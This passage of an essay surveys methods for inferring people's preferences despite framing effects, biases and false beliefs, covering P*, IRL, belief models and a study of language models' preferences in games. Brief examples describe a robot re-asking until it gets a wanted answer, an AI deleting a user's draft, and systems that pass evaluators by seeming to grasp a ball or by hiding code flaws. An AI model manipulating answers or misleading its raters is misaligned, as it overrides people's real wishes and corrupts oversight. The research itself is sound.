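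Counting versions is not a reliable way to settle the first comparison, because the count depends on which versions the designers happened to write. Home beats the office in three of the four versions. If the designers added three more plain questions with the office first, and the customer answered them as in the second row, the office would win by four to three, even though P* would stay the same.

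Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never contains a cycle if the observer knows what the person would choose from every set of options. Suppose P* ranked x above y, y above z and z above x. A person offered all three would have to choose one, but each has another available option ranked above it, which by definition means the person never chooses it. Maurice preferred home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to home. If he would stay at home when all three were possible, P* ranks home above Rome and Rome above mountaineering, but leaves home and mountaineering unranked because he sometimes picks each when he could have had the other. The observer gets a usable ranking without having to split his outcomes.

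They also prove that P* never ranks what a person chose below something else the person could have had. Any other rule with this property leaves at least as many pairs unranked.

Deferring to people's choices is also a weakness. If someone makes the same mistake in every frame, P* will include that mistake, so P* does not resolve the kind of underdetermination that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Bernheim and Rangel accept this because they treat choices as the guide to what is good for a person, whatever goals lie behind them. Salant and Rubinstein have reservations about that step and regard choice and well-being as separate concepts.

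### How much of a ranking survives?

A rule this cautious might leave nearly every pair of options unranked. Bouacida and Martin (2017), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, checked this with two sets of data. In the first, 102 students chose between plans for receiving €48 in instalments. The plans came in two groups of four, and each student made 22 choices, one from every combination of two or more plans within a group. Fifty-four students made choices that were inconsistent with their own other choices. For these students, P* still ranked 9.5 of the 12 pairs on average, though it didn't rank all 12 for any of them.

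The second data set covered ten years of grocery shopping by 1,190 people who lived alone. Every one of them made contradictory choices, but P* ranked 99.1% of the pairs of monthly baskets. That figure makes the rule look better than it is, because P* ranks one basket above another if the shopper never bought the second when the first was affordable, and with limited data the shopper may have had few chances to do so. The proof that P* never runs in a circle requires choices from every possible set, which the researchers hadn't observed, and P* ran in a circle for 21% of shoppers.

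Most people's ordinary inconsistency therefore seems to leave much of their ranking intact. But neither set of data came from an attempt to change people's answers, so the results don't show how much of the ranking would survive a series of leading questions.

### Order, wording and a fixed list of questions

Randomising the order and wording stops an asker from giving everyone the version that suits the asker. It also makes comparisons between groups fairer, since each group gets about the same mix of versions. But the average answer still depends on that mix, and a balanced mix can hide a language model's habit of always picking the same option letter.

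The observer therefore needs to record which version of the question each person received. Salant and Rubinstein illustrate why with a shopper who gives each product a weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product and buys the product with the highest score. With enough advertising, any product can win. An observer who sees only the purchases learns that the shopper sometimes buys each product, but can't infer the weights from that. An observer who also knows the number of advertisements can compare the weights. If the shopper buys B when A has twice as many advertisements as B, and buys A when it has three times as many, B's weight is between two and three times A's.

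Fixing the questions before seeing any answers also stops the asker from repeating a question until it gets a particular answer. Suppose someone with no settled view has a 30% chance of saying "home" each time a robot asks. A robot that keeps asking until it hears "home", and gives up after five tries, will get that answer 83% of the time. It can't do this if its designers have fixed the number of questions and the way to combine the answers. They could still put a leading question on the list, so it helps if whoever writes the list gains nothing from the result.

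With a fixed list, an honest observer also can't choose each question based on earlier answers, even though doing so can save a lot of time. But questions chosen only to save time can mislead the person answering about what the robot is unsure of. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question may be to show one movement that stays low and stacks the dishes properly, and another that stays high and never stacks them. A person watching will think the robot is confused about stacking, and might answer that question instead of the one about height.

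Habibian and colleagues designed a robot that chooses questions both to learn a person's preferences and to show the person what it has learned. For example, it would show two movements that both end with the dishes properly stacked but differ in height along the way. In simulations and studies with people, this robot learned as quickly as existing methods and gave people a better idea of what it had learned. When questions were chosen only for the information they would give the robot, people understood its learning no better than when questions were random.

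Sometimes the observer's purpose determines the full list of questions to ask. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (Kumar, 2026) studies observers who want to learn one thing about a person's ranking and nothing more. They offer menus, and the person picks a favourite from each. If any list of menus can reveal exactly this, only one does so without a redundant menu, and Kumar shows how to construct it. Suppose a film service offers films A, B and C, and the viewer can also choose to watch nothing. To find the viewer's favourite, or learn that they would rather watch nothing, the service needs one menu with all four options. To find every film the viewer would accept, it needs three menus, each offering a choice between one film and watching nothing.

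Some simple requests have no such list. Suppose the service wants to learn the viewer's two favourite acceptable films without learning which of the two comes first. If A is the viewer's favourite, the service can find out whether B or C comes second only by offering B and C without A. But a viewer whose two favourites are B and C would reveal which they prefer by answering the same menu. Kumar's result also applies to reward schemes in which the viewer receives one of the options, depending on their answer and a random draw. No such scheme can always make it best for the viewer to report the pair truthfully.

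These results leave an asker less room to choose convenient menus, but they don't stop the asker from framing them conveniently. Kumar assumes that the person has a fixed ranking without ties and always chooses by it. A confused learner could answer every menu on the right list, yet answer differently if someone reworded the menus.

### "No preference", and asking again

Letting people answer "no preference" removes some arbitrary answers, but the earlier results from language models show that the ranking then depends on how often the respondent chooses that option. The option also makes it easy to avoid a hard question.

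Someone who states no preference between two options may find them equally good or may not have thought about them. Or the options may serve values that have no common measure, a possibility that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues utility functions leave out. Improving one option slightly can help to tell these cases apart. A person who finds two jobs exactly equal should take whichever comes with an extra £100, while a person who can't compare a career in music with one in law probably still won't be able to if one of them pays £100 more.

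An observer should be just as careful about inferring indifference from inconsistent choices. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who takes the first good-enough option on a list. As the order changes, this person will take each of the good options at some point and seem indifferent between them. But they may like some much more than others, and would do better if the best ones came first.

Repeating a question after a delay can help when the effect of a frame wears off. In *Contracts with Framing*, Salant and Siegel (2018) expect the effect of sales tactics to wear off because, according to leading theories of cognition, less relevant and less frequent influences fade faster, and a buyer meets the seller's frame only at the point of sale. If someone answers "home" to a leading question and "office" to a plain one a week later, the observer has reason to distrust the first answer.

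An answer that stays the same over time is harder to interpret. The first question may have changed the person's mind, as false feedback did in the choice blindness follow-up, or the person may remember their first answer and repeat it.

Delay can itself act as a frame. Someone who chooses on Monday what to eat on Friday may choose fruit, and then choose cake when Friday comes. One can argue that the earlier choice is better because temptation hadn't yet interfered, or that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. The choices alone can't show which argument is right, so Bernheim and Rangel prefer to keep both choices and leave the options unranked.

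### Comparing instruments and taking an answer apart

An observer who asks for choices, prices and ratings can detect a preference that appears under only one kind of question. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that people judge the same thing differently when they compare it with an alternative than when they judge it alone. An observer following the logic of P* would leave the two bets unranked for the students who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. Those students might still rank both bets above a much worse one, whether they were choosing or pricing.

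Measuring preferences in several ways helps only if the methods can fail in different ways. In Hung's study of language models, forced choices and self-predictions gave almost identical rankings, so their agreement added little to the evidence from either one alone. When methods disagree, comparing them doesn't show which to trust.

An answer can also be stable but leave out most of what matters. In a short dialogue by Armstrong, an AI asks a person what they really want. The person says "money" and, when asked whether they are sure, says yes. The second question tests the person's confidence but not what they mean by "money". If the AI assumes that people already know their full reward function, it will still treat the answer as confirmed and start maximising money.

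Armstrong's alternative is to describe a case in which someone has money without the things that usually go with it. The AI might ask how the person would feel about having a lot of money if they couldn't buy anything and everyone despised them. Someone who no longer wants the money in that case wanted it at least partly for what it buys or for other people's respect. This helps with the earlier problem of an observer mistaking a means, such as saving for retirement, for the end.

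The asker still chooses which case to describe. An asker who wants the person to value money less can ask about a rich man without friends, and one who wants the opposite can ask about a popular man who can't pay his rent. People also have little experience of cases like these, so they may have to make up a preference on the spot. An observer should therefore ask both about people who have money without its benefits and about people who have those benefits without money, and give less weight to answers about very strange cases.

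Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a robot that looks for gaps in what people have shown it. In their example, a person teaches it to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it. Merker and colleagues assume that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

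exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

where φᵢ measures a feature, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the behaviour. If the product is zero, the person may not have cared or may not have been paying attention.

The robot calculates how much each feature varies between demonstrations. It compares this with the variation in simulations where the feature did or didn't matter to work out which features the person probably neglected. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that take this into account. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it assumes that the person's attention to the laptop differed between the two sets. Merker and colleagues report that this method recovered the reward significantly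 better than asking random questions or just collecting more demonstrations. In a study with a physical robot, people also gave more informative demonstrations after hearing the explanation than after getting no guidance or just watching the robot.

Naming the laptop reminds people of it, but it may also suggest that they should keep the cup away. If someone who didn't care does so for that reason, the robot will infer that they cared from the start. The robot also uses a language model to estimate which features are likely to matter, so it may never ask about a concern that the model rates as irrelevant.

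### Who decides which frames count?

All of these safeguards require someone to decide which ways of asking are acceptable. Bernheim and Rangel let the observer exclude choices that seem a poor guide to the agent's preferences, and in the parcel example these exclusions change the result a great deal.

| Versions the observer excludes | What P* ranks |
|---|---|
| None | Home above the locker |
| Plain, office first | Home above the office and the locker |
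| Mentions energy, office last | Home and the office above the locker |
| Both of these | Home above the office, and the office above the locker |

Excluding a version of a question can add rankings but never remove any. Someone who profits from home deliveries therefore needs to disqualify only the question that puts the office first, and could plausibly argue that this order is biased. But including every conceivable version can leave too little ranked. In Cake or Death, the dull question and the seductive one together leave cake and death unranked. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices could become almost useless as a guide if every possible situation counted, and suggest leaving out situations that confuse or manipulate people. People can disagree, though, about whether the question about American reporters manipulated respondents or reminded them of a principle.

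It can also be unclear whether something is a frame. Salant and Rubinstein warn against applying their model when the extra information is relevant to a rational choice. For example, a matchmaker who picks a different man for each woman isn't being inconsistent. The energy a delivery uses may likewise be a good reason to choose the locker. An observer who takes that view might keep only the two versions that mention energy and conclude that a well-informed customer prefers home to both alternatives.

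To tell whether something is part of the option or a frame, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. An irrelevant number that the person saw just before choosing affects only how they choose, so it is a frame.

This test gives no clear answer for Armstrong's example of drunkenness. Suppose someone plans while sober to leave a party at eleven, but at eleven is drunk and wants to stay. If alcohol has only clouded their judgement, it is a frame, and a friend deciding for them can reasonably discount what they say. If it has made the party more fun, it is more like hunger, which Bernheim and Rangel treat as a circumstance that affects how good an option is. It has probably done both, and asking the person to decide doesn't help much because, as Armstrong pointed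 out, they will probably be sober when asked.

*Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (Armstrong, 2017) describes an agent that cares about long-term rewards and short-term pleasures but discounts future pleasures much more steeply. It makes long-term plans and abandons them whenever a pleasure comes close. One remedy is to freeze its present priorities for good. If long-term rewards keep 99% of their weight with each turn into the future and pleasures keep 50%, then ten turns ahead pleasures have about a thousandth of the weight of long-term rewards, so freezing nearly eliminates them. A second remedy, discounting both at the same rate, has the opposite fault, because pleasures then count for far more in long-term plans than they did before. A third is to find consistent priorities that produce roughly the agent's actual mix of work and indulgence.

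He considers none of these ideal. In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy argued that freezing is correct by definition, because an agent designing its own successor would give it the goals the agent has now. But that favours whatever goals the agent has when it designs the successor, just as asking a sober person about drunkenness favours their sober preferences.

### Asking people how to ask them

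Perhaps people can decide for themselves which frames count, though their decision may also depend on how they are asked. The robot could ask its customers whether they want it to mention energy, and the party guest could say in advance whether to listen to them when they are drunk. This gives people some control over the procedure, but the robot still has to word its question, and many customers might say yes to "Would you like to know how much energy this uses?" and no to "Should we remind you about energy every time?" Bernheim and Rangel make the general point that letting someone choose between ways of choosing only creates another choice, with its own frames.

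Preferences about one's own preferences also tend to be conditional. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives the example of someone who wants to keep a belief even against strong evidence, but would want to drop it if most of their friends did. An observer who asks this person how to resolve a conflict may get a different answer after most of the friends have dropped the belief.

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes Armstrong's proposal to sort preferences by level. A system would start with the highest level, such as a person's views about how to resolve conflicts between their values, and work down, updating its procedure after each level. But if the person's views at the highest level conflict, the system has no higher-level views with which to resolve the conflict.

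It isn't clear where repeated revision would lead, either. *Meta-preferences are weird* compares it to water running downhill. The water might stop in a nearby lake, meaning the person would become a somewhat more consistent version of themselves. Or it might run to the sea, meaning many different people would end up with the same preferences and keep almost nothing of the ones they started with.

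In 2001, the economist David George proposed a more optimistic theory. He argued that when people's preferences change, their preferences about those preferences usually don't. Someone who starts smoking again may want cigarettes more than before and still wish not to want them. Even when both kinds of preference change, an observer can judge whether the person is better off, as long as the two don't change in step. Carroll and colleagues, who discuss the theory, knew of no test of it as of 2024.

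If George is right, the observer can often stop after one step. Suppose the party guest says, both sober and drunk, that when they are drunk, nobody should listen to them about driving home. Their sober and drunk answers differ about driving but match about whom to trust, so the observer can follow the sober choice without imposing its own view of alcohol. If the drunk guest instead says that their sober self is a coward whom everyone should ignore, the observer can't use the answers to choose between the two without imposing its own view.

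## Which assumptions about an agent's mistakes narrow the possibilities?

Suppose a person chooses A over B 70% of the time when a list shows A first, and 40% of the time when it shows B first. Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves A and B unranked, because the person sometimes picks each. An observer can rank them by assuming something about how the order distorts the choice, but that assumption can determine which option ranks higher.

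We can convert these percentages into reward gaps with the Boltzmann model, the noisy choice rule from earlier sections in which the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(βR). With β = 1, the gap R(A) − R(B) equals ln(P(A)/P(B)). The A-first list gives a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which favours A. The B-first list gives ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, which favours B. Now suppose the person has one true gap and each order adds a distortion to it.

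| What the observer assumes | True gap | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|
| The A-first list is neutral | 0.85 | A |
| The B-first list is neutral | −0.41 | B |
| The two orders distort equally in opposite directions | 0.22 | A, slightly |
| The A-first list is neutral, but the person tends to pick the worse option | −0.85 | B |

The 0.22 is the average of 0.85 and −0.41. If the two orders distort the choice in opposite directions but by different amounts, the person prefers B when the B-first list's distortion is less than about half the A-first list's, and otherwise prefers A.

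Asking ten thousand more times would make the 70% and the 40% more exact, but it wouldn't help the observer choose a row. The observer has two figures but three unknowns (the gap and two distortions), and each further frame adds an unknown of its own. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the observer needs what Armstrong calls a normative assumption, which is a claim about someone's preferences, beliefs or biases that observation can't fully establish.

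### Random error, or reasons the observer can't see

The simplest assumption is that mistakes are not systematically biased. This assumption works best when people know their options well and choose often. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, which its authors believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. The model had 360 million parameters and accounted for traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

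Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In their discrete choice models, people always pick what is best for them at the time, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see everything they see. Someone who picks B today may have a reason that isn't in the data.

Choices can't show which interpretation is right, because the formula gives the same probabilities either way. But the two interpretations can recommend opposite actions. Take the 70% figure, and let A be worth 0.85 and B nothing. If every choice of B is a slip, a system that always supplies A raises the person's average from 0.59 to 0.85. If the person picks B only when it is better that day, the same system lowers their average by 0.36. (This last figure assumes the particular spread of hidden reasons that produces the Boltzmann formula.)

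The same issue affects policy. In one study described in the survey, economists inferred Danish drivers' preferences from a period of very high taxes on new cars. They calculated that lower car taxes and higher fuel taxes would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. A model of buying habits would be enough to predict revenue and emissions, if it still held under the new taxes. The claim that most Danes would be better off also assumes that their purchases reflect what they want.

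Random error is a poor assumption when people repeat the same mistake. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People tend to underestimate how long their work will take, so the student probably wanted to finish earlier. An observer who allows only for random error has no reason to prefer this explanation to the opposite one, in which the student overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later.

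### Naming the mistakes

An observer who knows which mistakes people tend to make can include them in the model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modeled false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience that makes people abandon their plans. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person would rather take $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

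Evans and colleagues apply this to people walking to a meal. One walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If the first walker simply preferred doughnuts, they would have gone to another branch of the shop that was slightly closer to the start.

The program uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error is, given the route. For the walker who gave in, it infers that either the choices were very noisy or the walker failed to foresee the temptation. In the second case, the walker must value the café more than the doughnut, or they wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

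This can reverse the conclusion an observer would draw from counting choices. In another example, someone went to the doughnut chain twice and to the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. A version that left out impatience inferred that they preferred doughnuts and attributed the café visit to random error. The less likely the observer thinks large random errors are before seeing any choices, the further the probability rises above 59%.

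Allowing for more kinds of mistake also allows for more explanations. Suppose a noodle shop on the longer route is closed. The walker who took that route may have been avoiding doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The program keeps both possibilities, because one walk isn't enough to tell which is right.

Evans and colleagues then asked 120 people to rate explanations of the two walks. The participants had already seen two outings that suggested the walker liked the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. This shows that the program's reasoning resembles ordinary human reasoning in simple cases, but not that it is correct, because the walkers were figures on a map and had no real preferences to check the answers against.

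An observer can also attribute an agent's behaviour to the wrong kind of mistake. If it explains the graduate student's behaviour as impatience, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. Shah and colleagues point out that a system trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

### Learning the mistakes from tasks with known goals

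If the observer already knows what someone wants in one task, it can measure their mistakes there and correct for them elsewhere. Suppose the person with the two lists also chooses between C and D, and the observer knows that C is worth exactly 1 more to them. They choose C 84% of the time when it comes first and 59% of the time when it comes second. The Boltzmann gaps are 1.66 and 0.36, so coming first adds about 0.66 to the true gap and coming second subtracts about 0.64. Correcting the earlier figures for A and B gives 0.19 from one list and 0.23 from the other. These are close, which is some evidence that order affects both choices in the same way.

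Shah and colleagues tried to infer rewards from the moves of simulated agents on a grid where some squares were rewarding and others harmful. Some of the agents were impatient, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some planned only a few steps ahead. The researchers used tasks with known rewards to train a neural network to predict an agent's moves from the map and the rewards. They then kept the network fixed and, for each new task, searched for the rewards that would make it predict the agent's actual moves.

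Learning an agent's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network only approximated planning, and its inaccuracies hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better overall. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on existing knowledge of human biases. They expected the method to improve as researchers built better planning networks.

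They also tried a method that didn't need known goals and instead assumed the agent was close to optimal. It handled different kinds of agent better, but the network's inaccuracies again outweighed the benefit.

Both versions assume that an agent makes the same mistakes in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have separate rules of thumb for different tasks. The goals that the observer treats as known can also be wrong. An experimenter can tell someone to reach a shop as quickly as possible, but if the person also enjoys walking through the park, the observer will record their detour as a planning error and may then dismiss a liking for parks in every later task.

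### Modelling what the person believes

Many apparent mistakes are sensible actions based on false beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Knowing that he hates anchovies would suggest that he misread the label.

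The less often Ben misreads labels, the more his choice of can reveals about what he wants. Suppose the observer starts out 95% sure that Ben wants tuna, and Ben then takes the anchovies. If he picks up the wrong can one time in ten, the probability that he wants tuna is still 68%. If he does so one time in a hundred, it falls to 16%.

In Armstrong's poker example, Alice might call because she wants to win the money and believes her hand is better than Bob's, or because she wants to lose to him and believes his is better. Asking her may not help, because poker players have good reason to hide how they read their opponents, and people often hide whom they are attracted to. Watching her in more situations can help, but in more complicated situations, more beliefs and motives could explain what she does.

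*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies the idea to people who rate the work of AI systems. In an early experiment it cites, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators saw the hand in front of the ball on video, thought it was holding the ball, and approved. An observer who knows what the evaluators believed can infer that they approved of grasping the ball, not of hovering in front of it.

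In their model, a person's rating of an observation o is

rating(o) = Σ bᵢ(o) wᵢ

where bᵢ(o) is how strongly the person believes that feature i is present and wᵢ is how much they value it. An observer who knows the beliefs can solve for the values, then apply them to the features that are actually there. Lang and Forré prove that the observer can work out how the person would value every possible outcome if the believed features in the rated examples are varied enough to make up, in combination, those of any outcome that could occur.

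One of their examples concerns computer code with a security hole. Suppose an evaluator gives valid code 5 points and would take off 10 for a hole (these numbers are invented). The evaluator misses the hole in one program and gives it 5. An observer who assumes evaluators notice everything infers that this one doesn't care about holes. If the observer knows the evaluator missed the hole, the rating provides no information about the evaluator's attitude to holes, and the observer can't rule out that the evaluator likes them.

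If the evaluator then notices a hole in another valid program and rates it −5, the second observer can work out the 10-point penalty and apply it to the program in which the evaluator missed the hole. This works as long as the observer knows which hole the evaluator saw, even if the evaluator doesn't become more observant.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody will have an exact model of an evaluator's beliefs, and suggest using a broader one that can represent everything the exact model could. A broader model still gives the right answer if the ratings leave only one possibility open, but it always leaves at least as many possibilities open as the exact model would. They propose building such models from the internal features of large AI systems, and leave testing to future work.

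Even a perfect model of an agent's beliefs doesn't determine what counts as a mistake. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because they wrongly think it hardly affects their health. The observer can work out that this person wants a cigarette and would stop wanting one if they knew the facts, but must decide separately whether to serve the current preference or the informed one.

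### Evidence from inside the agent

An observer could look for the cause of a mistake instead of assuming one. Suppose a camera tracks the person's eyes as they read the B-first list. On 43% of occasions, they take B without looking at A. On the other 57%, they look at both and choose A 70% of the time, which accounts for the 40% overall rate of choosing A. So when they consider both options, they choose A equally often in both frames. This supports a gap of 0.85 and inattention as the cause of the mistakes.

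But the recordings show only where the person looked. Perhaps they skipped A because they already knew they wanted B that day. The observer still has to assume that not looking is a lapse rather than a decision, although that assumption is easier to defend than one about the size of a distortion.

Brain recordings raise a similar problem. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience research suggesting that the brain compares options by calculating their expected value. He distinguishes this total value from basic reward, which is how good or bad an experience is in itself. A woman may give a flu vaccination a high total value because it prevents flu, but find the injection unpleasant. An observer who finds a brain signal that is strong whenever she thinks about the vaccination still has to determine whether it represents total value or basic reward.

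As with Alice's program, the observer needs labels that aren't in the recordings. Armstrong warns that the simple patterns an algorithm finds in behaviour will typically mix preferences, beliefs and biases, because otherwise behaviour alone would separate the three.

### How people read one another

People infer each other's preferences all the time, apparently without much trouble. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident this person doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom. He infers this from things nearly everyone values, such as health.

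He argues that AI systems should make the same kind of inference from one value to another. If flu is worth −10 to someone, and vaccination lowers their chance of catching it from 20% to 5%, then being vaccinated is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to them, apart from any discomfort. An observer that records only their choice to be vaccinated might conclude that they like injections. An observer that represents why they value vaccination can predict that they would welcome an equally effective pill. This helps with the earlier problem of the saver, where an observer could mistake a means for an end.

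To make this inference, the observer needs to know what people believe about causes and which values are basic. Human observers get much of this from their own experience. Armstrong says they understand other people largely through empathy, by projecting their own preferences and beliefs onto them. An AI system might copy this ability from people, but Armstrong's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios apply here too. The system may need only a few examples to identify the ability, or the ability may be so tangled with the rest of the brain that the system would already need to understand people to find it.

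A system that starts with the wrong conventions may also be hard to correct. Suppose it treats people as sincere only when they are emotional and in public. If a user calmly explains in private that this is wrong, the system will treat the explanation as insincere.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Preferences should affect both, while some biases affect mainly one. For example, people discount the future more in their actions than in what they say they want. If someone approves of saving but spends everything they earn, the difference may come from impatience or from a wish to sound responsible. The commenter accepted that the observer would still need to be told what counts as a bias, but he hoped the comparison would reduce how much it needed to be told.

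### What more situations add

Watching an agent in several environments can separate motives that one environment leaves mixed together. Suppose the woman who walks to the station goes on 88% of ordinary days and stays at home on the rest. With β = 1, going is worth 2 more to her than staying at home. On days without trains, she goes 27% of the time, so going is worth 1 less than staying at home. The walk itself is therefore worth −1 to her, and the train is worth 3.

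This calculation assumes that she knows when there are no trains. If she never checks, she will set out 88% of the time on those days too, and the observer will conclude that trains are worth nothing to her and that she loves the walk. The calculation also assumes that she tends to choose what is better for her. If she usually did the opposite, she could hate trains, like the mouse that hates cheese but always picks the worst plan.

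Observing an agent in more environments can't rule out that it always chooses the worst option. Shah and colleagues point out that assuming the agent plans the same way in each environment excludes some strange explanations of its behavior, but not this one, because always choosing the worst option is also a consistent way to plan. The proofs by Cao and colleagues that several environments are enough to infer an agent's preferences therefore apply only when the observer already knows what kind of rationality the agent has.

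An observer can learn far more about people's preferences when they have to decide under uncertainty. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell study people who must choose between two actions without knowing which is correct, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may be having a heart attack. If the doctor treats patients with a 12% risk but not those with an 8% risk, their threshold is around 10%, which means they regard a missed heart attack as about nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If doctors always knew whether a patient was having a heart attack, all competent doctors would make the same decisions, and an observer could learn nothing about this trade-off from them.

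Laidlaw and Russell prove that halving the error in the estimated threshold takes roughly twice as many decisions, and that the observer needs fewer decisions when more cases fall close to the threshold. The observer can also recover the trade-off when a doctor decides imperfectly by ignoring some of the test results, if it knows which ones. It can sometimes do so even without knowing which ones, if it has a suitable list of possibilities. But Laidlaw and Russell assume throughout that the doctor would rather be right than wrong, which excludes the opposite preference from the start.

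### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

No model of human mistakes will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard IRL models before the inferred reward goes wrong, and found that even mild departures can lead to large errors.

An observer who ignores occasional lapses of attention can greatly underestimate a strong preference. Suppose someone values A 10 points more than B and follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1. They would choose B about once in 22,000 choices. But if their attention lapses once in every hundred choices and they pick at random, they choose B about once in 200. An observer who uses the same model without lapses infers a gap of about 5.3 points instead of 10. If getting A instead of B meant losing 7 points elsewhere, a system relying on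 this estimate would wrongly choose B.

Mistaken beliefs can have a similar effect. Suppose the doctor thinks every risk is twice as high as it really is, and treats anyone whose risk seems to be above 20%. The doctor then treats patients whose real risk is above 10%. An observer who assumes that the doctor judges risks correctly will conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor actually considers it four times as bad.

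Better prediction doesn't necessarily expose these errors. The observer's model of the doctor predicts every decision correctly, because a threshold of 10% on the real risk and a threshold of 20% on the doctor's estimate select the same patients. The difference appears only if something changes the doctor's estimates, such as a course on judging risk. The doctor would then treat fewer patients, and an observer with the wrong model would think the doctor's values had changed.

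### Estimating preferences and mistakes together in language models

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates both what a language model values and how imperfectly it acts on those values. The researchers had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games with a scripted partner. Depending on the game, players contribute to a public good, contribute to prevent a shared loss, or draw on a shared resource that can run out. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and the prompt described the rule the partner would follow.

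The researchers assume that a language model values an outcome according to

U = { θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE } / 10

Here X is the agent's own payoff, Y is its partner's payoff and E is an environmental score. The weight θₘ is how much the agent cares about money, θₐ is the share of that concern that goes to the partner, θₑ is how much the agent dislikes inequality, and θᵥ is how much it cares about the environment. Five more parameters describe how the agent falls short of the best choice. It may discount later rounds, look only one round ahead, tend to repeat its last action, choose with Boltzmann noise, or occasionally pick at random.

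A small contribution to the public good could come from selfishness or from short-sighted planning. Instead of attributing the choices entirely to preferences, the method gives a range of combinations of preferences and planning that fit them. Abels and colleagues also gave the language models 15 tasks for measuring preferences, ten established and five new ones they designed. In some of these, a model divides money between itself and someone else.

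In the tasks, all three language models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's when they had no instructions about what to value. In every game, they gave almost all of that weight to their own payoff. They also gave the environment less weight in the games.

Difficulty planning ahead can't fully explain the difference. In the last round of a game there is nothing left to plan for, yet the language models still earned more for themselves than the preferences inferred from the tasks would predict. If a language model has fixed preferences and reports them with error, some other error must explain this.

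The researchers then told the language models to adopt 24 sets of priorities. The inferred preferences broadly followed the instructions but did not capture the finer differences between them. When told to give money a weight of one third, the models had an average estimated weight of 0.47 in the games, compared with 0.48 when told to give it one half. When told to care only about the environment, they had an average estimated environmental weight of 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the shared-loss game, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

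Estimating preferences and mistakes together predicted language models' choices in new scenarios better than assuming that they followed their instructions perfectly. It also did better than keeping the instructed preferences and estimating only the mistakes, which suggests that mistakes alone don't explain the departures from the instructions. A statistical model fitted to one game usually predicted the action chosen in another game at least as accurately as assuming perfect obedience did.

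This is good evidence that the estimates capture something that lasts from one game to another, but weaker evidence that they separate preferences from mistakes correctly. The researchers transferred both sets of parameters together to predict choices in a new game, so the predictions might have been good even if the method had classed some selfishness as short-sightedness. Abels and colleagues accept that joint estimation doesn't establish a unique separation.

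The method makes the normative assumptions that a language model doesn't tend to choose worse outcomes over better ones (the Boltzmann parameter can't be negative) and doesn't want to harm the environment for its own sake. It also requires the weights on money, inequality and the environment to add up to 1, ignoring the sign of the inequality weight, because strong preferences pursued carelessly can produce the same choices as weak ones pursued carefully. Finally, it assumes that language models plan well unless their choices are evidence against this.

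The study used only one description of each game and one wording of each set of priorities, so its results don't show how much of the low environmental weight in the shared-resource game came from the incentives and how much from the description. Testing this would require several descriptions of the same game. If the estimates changed between descriptions, the researchers would need to decide whether to treat that as a change in the language model's preferences or as another kind of mistake to add to the five.

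## How should a system act when several preferences still fit?

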